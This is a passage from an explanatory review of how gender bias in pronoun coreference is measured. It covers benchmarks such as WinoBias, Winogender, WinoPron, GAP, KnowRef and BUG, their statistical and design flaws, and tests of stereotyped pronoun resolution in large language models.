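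For the neural system, the gap is less than half as large when grammar can settle the answer. In the first section's example, a one-point penalty for gender changed the answer because the surgeon led the nurse by only half a point. If a clear grammatical cue had given the surgeon a three-point lead, the penalty would have reduced it to two, and the system would still have favoured the right answer by about 7 to 1.

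A rough calculation fits this explanation. It treats F1 as accuracy and assumes that the system solves some sentences whatever the pronoun, follows the stereotype in others, and guesses at random in the rest. The share it solves is then twice its average score minus one, which is 23% for type 1 and 66% for type 2. The share in which it follows the stereotype equals the bias gap. Among the sentences it can't solve, it follows the stereotype about 35% of the time in type 1 and 33% in type 2. These rates are nearly the same, so grammar seems to have helped the system solve more sentences without changing how often it followed the stereotype in the others.

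The other two systems didn't show the same pattern. The feature-based system had a larger gap on type 2 than on type 1, and its average score was only slightly higher, so it apparently made little use of the grammar. The rule-based system's gap shrank, but its scores also fell sharply.

Rudinger and colleagues recommended using both tests because they have different strengths. Winogender includes "they", varies its sentence structure more, and has been checked by people. WinoBias is larger and separates sentences where grammar shows who the pronoun refers to from those that require world knowledge. Each WinoBias sentence also names two occupations. This makes the gender cue more distracting, since stereotypes can make a system both less likely to link "she" to the physician and more likely to link it to the secretary.

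### What a pass and a failure mean

Both teams warned that their tests can show that a system is biased, but not that it is free of bias. The tests cover a few dozen occupations, chosen using American statistics, and leave out first names and family roles. A system can also pass because it is bad at the task. One that always chose the first person mentioned would have no bias gap on WinoBias, because its answers would never depend on the pronoun. A small gap therefore means little unless accuracy is also high.

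A gap can also be too small to distinguish from chance. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many sentences a test needs before anyone can conclude with 95% confidence that a system is biased. If half of the sentences are pro-stereotypical and the gap is δ (0.05 for 5 points), the number is

n > 3.689 × (8 + 4δ/3) / δ²

Detecting a gap of 5 points requires 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as WinoBias has. The 3,160 sentences in WinoBias are enough to detect only gaps of at least 9.75 points.

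This estimate is very cautious. The 8 in the formula assumes the largest possible variance, which occurs only if a system gets every sentence wrong. For a system that gets 40% wrong, the 8 becomes 3.2, and a 5-point gap requires about 4,800 sentences. The formula also treats all sentences as unrelated, but WinoBias has two versions of each, and comparing them removes a lot of noise. Zhao and colleagues used a randomisation test, which estimates how often shuffling the results between the two conditions would produce a gap as large as the real one. By this test, even the feature-based system's 4.6-point gap was statistically significant, with fewer than 800 sentences. The choice of method can determine the conclusion for a gap of two or three points, but gaps of 20 or 30 points are convincing by either method.

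### Faulty sentences and harmless rewordings

Neither calculation helps if the test sentences are faulty. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked all the Winogender templates and a random sample from WinoBias. They found no problems in 58% of the Winogender pairs, 38% of the WinoBias type 2 pairs and 22% of the type 1 pairs. For two tests for language models that they also examined, the figure was 6% or less.

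Some of the problems are mistakes in grammar, as in "The cleaner wrote to the manager and ask him for advice." Others affect the answer, as in "The supervisor berated the accountant for his poor behavior", where WinoBias gives the supervisor as the correct antecedent, although most readers would choose the accountant. Some sentences also mix several stereotypes. When a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger, the result depends on beliefs about men's and women's strength as well as their jobs. In Winogender, some supposedly neutral participants, such as "homeowner", have gender associations.

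A grammatical mistake or a wrong answer key appears in both the "he" and "she" versions, so it should lower a system's accuracy more than it distorts the gap. An extra stereotype is more serious because it changes what the gap measures.

Even a sentence without faults can give a misleading result. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, reworded the Winogender templates in ways that shouldn't affect who the pronoun refers to. They added clauses such as "who just returned from the beach", added adjectives, or replaced words with near-synonyms. Then they counted how often each system gave different answers for "he" and "she". These are some of their results, for two coreference systems (built on the language models SpanBERT and Longformer) and two sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model:

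| Version of the sentences | SpanBERT | Longformer | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 15.4% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5% | 10.1% | 5.5% | 23.5% |
| Clause after the participant | 10.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 15.8% |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 25.5% |
| Near-synonyms | 7.9% | 12.1% | 7.5% | 15.8% |

SpanBERT and the small UnifiedQA model tie on bias in the original sentences. SpanBERT looks less biased than UnifiedQA when a clause is added after the occupation, but more biased when the same clause is added after the participant. The clause, which mentions the beach, can't have changed what either system had learned about engineers.

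According to Selvam and colleagues, the test also picks up patterns unrelated to occupations, such as linking "she" to the nearest person, or linking "he" to whoever comes after the verb "warned". Different answers for "he" and "she" show that the pronoun affected the answer, but not that a stereotype about the job was the reason.

The adjectives are a weak point because some of them, such as "beautiful", "gentle" and "strong", carry gender stereotypes themselves. The added clauses are more neutral, though, and they changed the results by similar amounts. The counts are also small, since 5.8% is 14 of 240 minimal pairs. Larger differences were more consistent across versions, and the large UnifiedQA model had the highest percentage of the four models in every version.

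Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) found similar results in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, which used templates for a different task, judging the emotion in a sentence. When they reworded 40 templates, 13 led to a different conclusion about gender bias. Nine of these went from showing a bias to showing none, three went from showing none to showing one, and one showed a bias in the opposite direction.

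### WinoPron

Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, repaired and extended Winogender. Apart from typing errors, they found three main flaws.

Of the 120 Winogender templates, 89 use the subject form of the pronoun ("he"), 27 the possessive ("his") and only 4 the object form ("him"). Researchers had been reporting a single result for all three grammatical cases.

Some pairs of templates also aren't parallel. In one template, a counselor discloses something to a patient, while in its partner the patient discloses something to the counselor. The pronoun refers to the person mentioned first in both, so a system that always chooses that person would get both right. Gautam (2026) points this out in *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work.

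Finally, 17% of the templates need a different verb form for "they" ("they were" instead of "he was"), so in those templates the version with "they" differs from the others in more than the pronoun.

The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* still describes Winogender as "an exceptionally clean test bed" because its answers come from the templates and not from annotators who might be biased. This is a good reason to trust the answers, but it doesn't address any of these flaws.

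WinoPron has 360 templates, 120 for each grammatical case, and fills each one with "he", "she", "they" and the neopronoun "xe" (or their other forms, such as "xem" and "xyr"), which makes 1,440 sentences. The sentences come in pairs that are identical up to the pronoun. For example, "The counselor informed the patient that his qualifications were in psychology" is paired with a sentence in which "his insurance" covers the sessions.

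Writing sentences with only one correct answer was difficult. If an advisor and a student discuss "their future", "their" could refer to both of them. A diagnosis could belong to either a doctor or a patient, because the doctor makes it and the patient receives it. The team rewrote the ambiguous sentences, and an independent annotator then agreed that 98.2% of the final sentences had a single correct answer.

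The team tested three kinds of system. LingMess and CAW-coref are specialised coreference systems from 2023, trained on annotated documents. SpanBERT is a language model with additional training for coreference. FLAN-T5 is a language model that follows instructions, so the team asked it who the pronoun referred to. These are the F1 scores:

| System | Winogender | WinoPron | he | she | they | xe |
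|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 85.5 | 64.4 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 |
| CAW-coref | 81.3 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 38.6 |
| SpanBERT base | 71.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| SpanBERT large | 82.0 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| FLAN-T5 small | 52.2 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| FLAN-T5 base | 66.6 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 66.1 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| FLAN-T5 large | 89.2 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 70.3 |
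| FLAN-T5 xl | 97.4 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| FLAN-T5 xxl | 97.5 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 87.3 |

(The last four columns are for WinoPron, and each includes all the forms of the pronoun.)

Every system scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by 10 points on average. About half of LingMess's 21-point drop comes from adding "xe". Its average for the other three pronouns is about 74, which is 11 points below its Winogender score.

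All the links LingMess made for "xe" were correct (100% precision), but it found only 4.4% of the links it should have made. It mostly failed to link "xe" to anyone, which fits Cao and Daumé's finding that systems often miss newer pronouns when looking for mentions. The problem with "they" is similar but milder. LingMess was about as precise with "they" as with "he" (79.1% and 79.7%), but it found only 58.9% of the correct links, compared with 78.6% for "he".

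The two largest FLAN-T5 models did almost as well with "xe" as with "he". Gautam and colleagues suggest that this is because FLAN-T5's instruction training included coreference tasks. The prompt may also have helped, because a question such as "Who is xyr referring to in this sentence?", followed by two options, makes it clear that "xyr" refers to a person. LingMess was given no such clue. SpanBERT wasn't either, but its scores for "xe" were only two or three points below those for "he", so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

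The pronoun's grammatical case made a large difference to accuracy for every system except the smallest FLAN-T5 model, which scored near chance throughout. The largest FLAN-T5 model answered correctly for 96.3% of the subject pronouns, 90.0% of the possessives and 78.6% of the object pronouns. One reason may be that "him" appears only about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training collections. Winogender has only four object pronouns, too few to show the effect of case clearly.

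The team also checked how often a system solved both sentences in a pair with the same pronoun. SpanBERT large did so for 41.2% of the pairs and was right about 69.7% of the individual sentences, which implies that it got exactly one sentence right in 57% of the pairs. In most of those, it probably chose the same person both times, whatever the ending of the sentence. Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs. The best result was 51.4%, from FLAN-T5 xl. Since that model was right about 88.5% of the individual sentences, its score for pairs seems to require correct answers to several different prompts.

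### Separating bias from inability

The scores for "he" and "she" are within three points of each other for every system. This doesn't mean that the systems are unbiased, because an average over all occupations can hide a preference for "he" with engineers and "she" with hairdressers. Wrong answers also don't prove bias, since a sentence may simply be too hard for the system. Gautam and colleagues therefore developed a measure that counts only errors the system could have avoided:

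1. Keep the pairs in which the system links each pronoun to one of the two people, whether or not it chooses correctly.
2. Of these, keep the pairs that the system solves with at least one pronoun, for example "he". This shows that it can tell the two sentences apart.
3. Look for another pronoun, for example "she", with which the system fails on the same pair. If it links "she" to the occupation too often, it has a positive bias between "she" and the occupation. If it links "she" to the other person too often, the bias is negative.

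A pronoun's final score is the number of biased pairs divided by the number of pairs that pass steps 1 and 2. Unlike the bias gap, this measure works for any number of pronouns and doesn't need employment statistics to define stereotypes.

By this measure, SpanBERT base was more biased than SpanBERT large. Some biases were familiar, such as the large model's tendency not to link "he", "him" and "his" to secretaries, or "she" to accountants and plumbers. Others made less sense. For example, the base model had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their".

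The team compared sets of biased occupations using the Jaccard index, which is the number of occupations two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For "she" and "her" as an object, the index was 0 in both models, so the two forms shared no biased occupations. The highest value for any two forms of the same pronoun was 0.29. The two models' sets also overlapped little, with values between 0.10 and 0.32, although the models had the same training data. Gautam concludes that pronouns are "a noisy stand-in for gender", because different forms of the same pronoun don't behave alike.

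The low overlap could simply reflect how the sentences are worded. WinoPron has only one pair of sentences for each combination of occupation and case, so a single verb or phrase can determine whether "surgeon" counts as biased for "her". Selvam and colleagues' results suggest that many of these labels would change if the sentences were reworded. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe each result as one point in a distribution. Testing several pairs for each combination would show whether the biases depend on case. Until then, the totals for a whole system are more reliable than its list of biased occupations.

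### New uses and leaked sentences

Researchers now also use these sentences for purposes other than coreference resolution. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) points out that the WinoBias sentences can be used with several metrics, each showing a different aspect of bias. Results from Winogender or WinoBias are therefore not always comparable.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares two families of language models trained on the same text. Most of the models were too small to do well at coreference, so the researchers had them predict the missing pronoun in Winogender's "gotcha" sentences. Both families favoured masculine pronouns, and larger models predicted feminine ones more often. This test measures which pronoun a model predicts, not whether it can identify who a given pronoun refers to.

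In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used Winogender to test reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. They recorded whether each model gave a higher score to the masculine, feminine or neutral version of a sentence. They also ran StereoSet, which compares stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements. Of the five models they studied closely, the one that appeared least biased on one test had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on the other, which is direct evidence that passing one test is a poor guide to performance on another.

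Another problem is that public test sentences can end up in training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model's training text contained 132 Winograd schemas, though in a different format from the one used for testing. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites earlier research in which accuracy on such puzzles fell significantly after researchers minimised the overlap with training data.

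These findings concern the original Winograd schemas and don't show how much leakage has affected Winogender or WinoBias, but both have been public since 2018. A model that had memorised their answers would have almost no bias gap on these sentences, even if it still relied on stereotypes in new ones. It is unclear whether memorisation explains FLAN-T5's near-perfect Winogender scores. Its scores fell on WinoPron, but pronoun case can explain most of the drop, since the largest model still scored 96.7 on the sentences with subject pronouns.

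To keep WinoPron out of training data, Gautam and colleagues did not release the sentences as plain text, and they avoided testing commercial models whose owners might keep the sentences. They still advise caution about results from any model trained on data from after August 2024, which now includes most models in use.

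## Reliance on gender cues in natural text

The sentences in Winogender and WinoBias are deliberately difficult and offer few clues to the antecedent. Ordinary writing often makes the antecedent clearer, for instance by repeating a name or staying with one person for several sentences. A system that fails the constructed tests might therefore make few gendered errors in a news article or an encyclopedia entry. To test this, researchers have collected passages that people wrote for other purposes. But real passages about women differ from those about men in more than gender.

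### Names of the same gender

In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) built a test called GAP ("gendered ambiguous pronouns") from 4,454 English Wikipedia passages. Each passage contains a pronoun and two names of the same gender, so the pronoun's gender can't show which name is right. In one passage, a curler named Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". A system has to decide for each name whether the pronoun refers to it, which gives 8,908 pronoun–name pairs. In 490 passages, the pronoun refers to neither name.

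Because Wikipedia skews male, the automatic search returned nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. The team therefore sampled passages with feminine pronouns more heavily until the numbers were equal. Many of these passages were about characters in films and television series.

The team ran four systems that had learned from OntoNotes or been tuned on it. These are their F1 scores on the development half of GAP:

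| System | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine ÷ masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (Stanford) | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 |
| Statistical (Stanford) | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 |
| Neural, 2016 | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 |
| Neural, 2017 (Lee and colleagues) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 |

Every system scored 5 to 10 points lower on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones. A program that picked a name from the passage at random also did worse on feminine pronouns, scoring 39.3 compared with 43.6 on masculine ones. Random guessing can't be biased, so the feminine passages must be harder. When Webster and colleagues limited the program to the two listed names, it scored 47.5 on masculine pronouns and 50.5 on feminine ones, which suggests that the feminine passages contain more names that a system could wrongly choose.

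Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, confirmed this by marking every personal name in the test half. The feminine passages had 6.30 names on average and the masculine ones 5.55. The correct name was also further from the pronoun in the feminine passages. Its average rank among the names, counting from the nearest, was 2.32, compared with 1.86 in the masculine passages.

To correct for this, they gave each passage a weight. They chose the weights so that masculine and feminine passages with the same number of names counted equally in total, and did the same for passages with the correct name in the same position. The weights raised the random program's ratio of feminine to masculine accuracy from 0.85 to exactly 1. Kocijan and colleagues then scored 16 newer systems both ways, including these:

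| System | F1 | Accuracy ratio | Weighted accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, without training on GAP | 50.0 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| BERT, trained on GAP | 75.2 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Neural, 2018 | 73.3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Coreference system using BERT large | 85.6 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Coreference system using SpanBERT large | 87.7 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The weights made almost no difference to these systems, perhaps because additional names cause fewer errors in better systems. Most of these systems still did worse on feminine pronouns. SpanBERT large had the highest F1 of all 16, but not the most equal accuracy.

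However, the weights balance only two properties of the passages. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, removed the other differences by writing four versions of each passage. They started with 2,585 passages from fiction, each with two men and two women, and kept 1,002 after checking and balancing them. In the second version, the two men swap names, and so do the two women. The third and fourth versions reverse everyone's gender and change words like "gentleman" to match, so masculine and feminine pronouns appear in the same stories.

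On GAP, SpanBERT large was 5.3 points more accurate for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones. On the matched passages, the difference was 1.9 points. On the fiction passages before any swapping, the system was 3.2 points more accurate for feminine pronouns. The content of the passages can evidently create a difference of several points in either direction, so the 5.3 points on GAP are a poor estimate of the effect of gender itself.

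A difference between averages can also understate the effect of gender, because a system that favours men in some passages and women in others may have similar average accuracy for both. Xie and colleagues therefore counted how often a system was right on one version of a passage and wrong on another. For SpanBERT large, this happened in 7.5% of the pairs of versions that differed in gender and 6.0% of the pairs that differed only in who had which name, which leaves 1.5 percentage points for gender. For BERT base, the weakest of the four systems, the figures were 20.8% and 16.0%. BERT large had no significant difference in average accuracy, but by this count gender did affect its answers.

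These effects are real but small, and they concern names rather than occupations. As *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* points out, GAP covers only links between pronouns and names, so a system that strongly associates nurses and surgeons with particular genders would rarely use those associations on it.

### Removing gender as a clue

GAP compares how well systems do on men and women. In *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2019) tested how well systems do when gender can't help them. They searched Reddit, Wikipedia and film subtitles for sentences with two people followed by a pronoun. Many of these sentences were easy because the two people differed in gender. In "Warren tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept", "she" rules out Warren. The researchers changed "Warren" to "Wanda", so a system has to use the fact that the person who receives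 an apology is the one who can refuse it.

The resulting collection, KnowRef, has 7,455 training sentences and 1,269 test sentences. Six people checked the test sentences, and the team kept only those on which at least five agreed. People chose the correct name 92% of the time in a sample of 100.

The five coreference systems did far worse. When they chose one of the two names, they were right 49% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate system, a neural one, left the pronoun unlinked in 42% of the sentences. Adding the KnowRef training sentences to its usual training data raised that system's accuracy to 65%.

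One would expect these results from systems that normally depend on gender (and on number, which KnowRef also removes as a clue). They don't show how large that dependence is, because Emami and colleagues reported no scores for the unaltered sentences, some of which the systems may also have resolved incorrectly.

A second test gives more direct evidence about the rule-based system. The researchers swapped the two names, so that "Alex tells Paulo, but he does not believe him" became "Paulo tells Alex, but he does not believe him", which changes the correct name from Paulo to Alex. The system never changed its answer. Emami and colleagues attribute this to Bergsma and Lin's noun list, because the system tends to link "he" to whichever name has the higher masculine score. The system can therefore choose between two men based on how consistently journalists happened to use each name with "he".

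The other four systems changed their answers in 62% to 78% of the sentences. The researchers call this "consistency" and treat it as a sign that a system uses the context. But a system that always chose the first name would also change its answer whenever the names switched places. This may be why the statistical system scored 76% for consistency but only 50% for accuracy.

### Occupations in real sentences

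In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) introduced BUG, a collection of sentences that tests occupational stereotypes, which GAP and KnowRef do not. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns in which a pronoun usually refers to a person identified by occupation, such as an officer who "distinguished himself". Searching Wikipedia and two collections of medical research for these patterns, they found 108,419 sentences. They used US employment figures to determine whether each sentence fitted the stereotype.

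| Type of sentence | Number |
|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical | 54,009 |
| Anti-stereotypical | 29,877 |
| Neutral | 24,533 |
| With a masculine pronoun | 82,270 |
| With a feminine pronoun | 26,149 |

The patterns sometimes link a pronoun to the wrong person. For example, in a sentence about "a physician who respects her autonomy", the pronoun refers to the patient, but the pattern assigns it to the physician. When 17 people checked about 1,700 sentences, they judged 85% of the labels to be correct.

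Levy and colleagues used the checked sentences to test a coreference system built on SpanBERT. It scored 65.1 overall, but did 10.2 points better with masculine pronouns than with feminine ones, and 6.0 points better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect coreference in real sentences too, though less than in WinoBias, where an older neural system had a bias gap of 13.5 points even on the easier type of sentence. Levy and colleagues suggest that the newer system's size explains the improvement, but the comparison can't settle this because the sentences also differ.

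The two gaps in BUG overlap. Most of its pronouns are masculine and about two-thirds of its jobs are male-dominated, so the pro-stereotypical sentences contain a larger share of men. Totals for the full collection imply a share of about 83%, compared with 63% in the anti-stereotypical sentences. A general weakness with feminine pronouns could therefore account for roughly two points of the six-point gap between the two sets of sentences.

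As the pronoun got further from the occupation, the system's accuracy on both kinds of sentence moved closer to random guessing, and the gap between them shrank. A small gap for distant pronouns therefore shows only that the system does poorly on both kinds.

### Hiding one cue at a time

Cao and Daumé separated the different kinds of gender cue in an experiment with both people and software. They collected Wikipedia passages in the same way as Webster and colleagues, each with one pronoun and two names, but didn't require the names to have the same gender. They called the collection MAP, for "maybe ambiguous pronoun". They could hide four kinds of cue:

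1. Pronouns: replace "he" and "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze".
2. Names: replace each name with a random surname and an initial.
3. Gendered nouns: replace words like "sister" with neutral ones like "sibling".
4. Titles: delete "Mrs", "Sir" and similar words.

One passage describes Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the sister of US president Lyndon B. Johnson, and mentions the library where "she" worked. With all gender cues hidden, Bobbitt becomes M. Booth, the sibling of T. Schneider, the 36th president, and "she" becomes "they".

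Cao and Daumé hid each kind of cue separately in the original text. Then they started with all the cues hidden and restored the pronouns, first alone and then together with each of the other three cues. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose a name for each pronoun and said how sure they were.

The workers' accuracy fell most when the pronouns' gender was hidden. Hiding the names also had a significant effect, but hiding the gendered nouns or the titles did not. This may be because fewer passages had these cues, with gendered nouns in 49% and titles in only 3%. Five coreference systems (three from Stanford University, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from the company Hugging Face) were less accurate than the workers throughout, but mostly followed the same pattern. Their accuracy also fell most when the pronouns' gender was hidden, and the rule-based system's accuracy fell a lot when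 the names were hidden too.

Cao and Daumé conclude that gender-based inferences, especially stereotypes, matter most in how people resolve pronouns. They argue mainly by comparing the text with all gender cues hidden to the version that restores only the pronouns. In the second version, the names, nouns and titles don't indicate anyone's gender. They argue that if "she" still helps a worker choose Booth, the worker must be relying on social gender, for instance on the belief that a president is unlikely to be a woman.

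This argument does not account for the other pronouns in the passage, since restoring the pronouns brings back every "he" and "she", not only the one the worker has to resolve. If the text has already mentioned "Schneider and his staff", a reader can rule out Schneider as the antecedent of "she" without any beliefs about the gender of presidents. Some of the benefit of restoring the pronouns may therefore come from agreement with other pronouns in the text.

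Comparing the original text with the version that hides only the pronouns is even less informative about stereotypes. A reader can link "she" to Anna rather than Peter by naming convention, and to "Mrs Iwu" by the meaning of the title. Both links need a gendered pronoun, so hiding the pronouns also makes the names, nouns and titles useless as gender cues, while hiding the names leaves the nouns and titles available. Even a reader with no occupational stereotypes would probably lose the most accuracy when the pronouns were hidden. This also explains why the workers did about equally well with only the pronouns hidden and with everything hidden.

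The replacement pronouns may also have caused some of the loss. "They" can refer to both people at once, and many readers have rarely seen "xey" or "ze". Cao and Daumé gave the workers examples of these pronouns in advance, which should have reduced the problem but may not have removed it.

The problem is more serious for the systems. In the shorter version of their paper, Cao and Daumé measured how often the same five systems recognised a pronoun as a mention, using documents about transgender and non-binary people. Every system found at least 95% of the pronouns "he" and "she". The systems averaged about 90% for "they" but only 13% for neopronouns, and two of the Stanford systems found no neopronouns. If the three replacements in MAP were equally common and the same rates applied, the systems would find only about 39% of the replaced pronouns. Their accuracy would then fall sharply even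 if gender had no influence on which name they chose.

Finally, people write differently when a pronoun would be unclear. Someone who writes "John and Mary visited her mother" expects the reader to choose Mary. If the names were "H. Martinez" and "R. Modi", the writer would probably write "Modi's mother" instead. Cao and Daumé raise this problem and describe their results as a kind of upper bound on the effect of gender cues.

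MAP is therefore good evidence that both people and systems rely heavily on gender, but it doesn't show how much of that reliance is stereotyping. Separate results for passages with same-gender and different-gender names would help, as would a version with the names hidden and "she" changed to "he" throughout. A worker whose answer then changed from Booth to Schneider would have to be relying on social gender.

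### Swapping everyone's gender

Zhao and colleagues (2018) used a swap of this kind on OntoNotes. They replaced names with codes, so that "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2", and asked Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite gendered phrases for the other gender. From the answers they derived rules, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father", and applied them throughout the text. Unlike hiding the pronouns, swapping preserves gender agreement. When a "mother" referred to as "she" becomes a "father" referred to as "he", the match between noun and pronoun is as useful as before. The swap changes how well the people in the text fit the stereotypes and the male skew that the system has learned.

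Automatically swapping gender in the OntoNotes texts barely changed the scores. F1 fell by half a point for the neural system and one point for the feature-based one, and mistakes in the swapping may have caused part of that drop. Both systems had been trained on texts with names replaced by codes, and the neural system still had a bias gap of 21.3 points on the harder WinoBias sentences. Its gender preferences were therefore strong, even though they seldom changed its answers in OntoNotes.

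The system could still do considerably worse on women with little change in its overall score. More than 80% of the people marked by a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male, so the swap makes more than 80% of them female. Suppose that these people account for a tenth of all mentions and that F1 behaves like a simple average. If the system scored eight points lower on women than on men, the swap would lower its overall score by only about half a point, which matches the observed drop.

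Webster and colleagues tested systems only on links between pronouns and names in the ordinary OntoNotes test documents. The neural system from 2017 scored 68.9 for masculine pronouns and 51.9 for feminine ones. But the statistical system scored almost the same on both, and the rule-based one did better on feminine pronouns. The feminine pronouns came from only 104 clusters, and the masculine and feminine passages weren't matched, so the 17-point difference may be largely due to a few difficult documents.

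The contrast between OntoNotes and WinoBias probably comes from the strength of the evidence other than gender. In most of OntoNotes, that evidence is likely to support the right candidate too strongly for a gender penalty to change the result. Repeated names are easy to link to their earlier mentions, and they greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns. If a paragraph mentions only one person, a stereotype cannot lead the system to choose someone else.

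Grammar can also be a strong cue. Webster and colleagues tried a simple rule that links a subject pronoun to the nearest name that is also a subject, and does the same for objects. The rule ignores gender, but it scored 66.9 on the test half of GAP, compared with 64.0 for the best of the four coreference systems. The rule's score is high for passages that the team chose for their difficulty.

Gender matters more when two people are equally prominent and the sentence structure allows the pronoun to refer to either, so a system has to understand the events to tell who is meant. This rarely happens in a biography that stays with one person, but it could happen in every paragraph of a hospital report about a doctor and a nurse.

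### The annotators' own guesses

Systems learn coreference from people's answers, so the workers' habits in MAP matter for training data too. If an annotator links "she" to the nurse in an ambiguous passage, the data records that guess as the correct answer. A system that learns to make the same guess is scored as correct, both in training and in any test labelled by similar annotators. Agreement among annotators does little to rule out such guesses, because people who share a stereotype will agree on them.

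An annotator who relies on gender can still choose the right label. Linking "she" to Anna instead of Peter is usually right, and even a guess based on a stereotype may be correct. Relying on gender is harmful when the text is ambiguous or supports the other person. MAP doesn't show how common these cases are in existing training data.

Automatic labels can contain the same assumptions. To label KnowRef's training sentences, Emami and colleagues used a list of 40,000 names to guess each person's gender, then chose the person whose guessed gender matched the pronoun as its referent. In a check of 100 sentences, 86 labels were right, 11 were wrong and 3 sentences had no clear answer. The names in the published sentences no longer reveal gender, but the labels still depend on those guesses.

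Annotators' confidence can help identify doubtful labels. In MAP, workers were less sure of their answers in the versions where they made more mistakes, so a dataset could record their confidence and leave the least certain pronouns unlinked. This wouldn't catch mistakes that annotators make confidently because of a stereotype.

Xie and colleagues used a stricter check. Three workers labelled each of the four versions of a passage, and the team discarded all four if the majority chose a different person in any of them. An answer that depended on the characters' genders was therefore unlikely to be kept. The method requires four times as many annotations, and it works best for fiction, because reversing everyone's gender in a news article or a biography often makes the text false.

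## Stereotypes in pronoun resolution by large language models

Researchers test chat models by asking them about a sentence or by examining the probabilities behind their next word. They look for three kinds of failure, which studies often mix together:

- a wrong answer when the sentence makes clear who the pronoun refers to
- a stereotyped guess when the sentence leaves it open
- a failure to say that the sentence is ambiguous

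### Answers and probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model who the pronoun refers to. The test in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) gives a model an ambiguous WinoBias sentence and three numbered options, the two occupations and "Unknown", and tells it to reply with a single number. Models tend to pick options in certain positions, so researchers often repeat each question with the options in a different order.

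The other method is to add an unfinished statement, such as 'The pronoun "his" refers to the', and compare the probabilities of the two occupations as the next word. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Falcon 40B, a 2023 model. When a physician compliments a nurse "on her thoroughness", the model gives "nurse" 83.0% and "physician" 1.7%. When "her" becomes "his", "nurse" gets 38.6% and "physician" 37.1%. A test that records only the more probable answer would mark both answers correct and find no bias. But chat models usually choose their words partly at random, according to these probabilities, so someone who asked about "his" could get the wrong answer almost half the time.

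The two methods can also disagree because a model can't handle the question format. On WinoBias sentences where grammar determines who the pronoun refers to, Pythia 12B (2023) gave the right occupation the higher probability 83.4% of the time. When Wang and colleagues turned the same sentences into three-option multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell to 33.8%, about what guessing would produce. Its fairness score rose from 0.78 to 0.999, where 1 means the pronoun's gender makes no difference. Pythia was not trained to follow instructions, so it presumably chose letters with little regard to the sentence.

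Some studies, like *Seq vs Seq*, hide the pronoun and measure which one the model predicts, rather than how it interprets a given pronoun. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, found that OpenAI's models favoured masculine pronouns in WinoBias sentences, with shares from 66% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-4 Turbo (2023), compared with 49% for human raters. This preference does not always depend on the job. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that eight of ten open models chose "he" by default for accountants, architects and bakers alike.

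A good score on such a test can even mean that a model's choices match stereotypes. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested whether six open models' confidence in a pronoun matched how often they were right. They counted a pronoun as right if human annotators had marked it as the more stereotypical choice.

### Ambiguous sentences in 2023

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) ran an early test of chat models in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*. They suspected that the models had seen WinoBias in training, so they wrote 15 new sentences, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift." Here "she" could refer to either person. Each sentence had four versions, with the two occupations in either order and with "he" or "she". Changing the order helps separate gender stereotypes from other tendencies, such as always choosing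 the subject of the sentence.

The researchers tested four unnamed models released in 2023 on each of the 60 versions three times. When the pronoun was "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation. When it was "he", they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. The models mentioned the ambiguity in only 5% of their answers.

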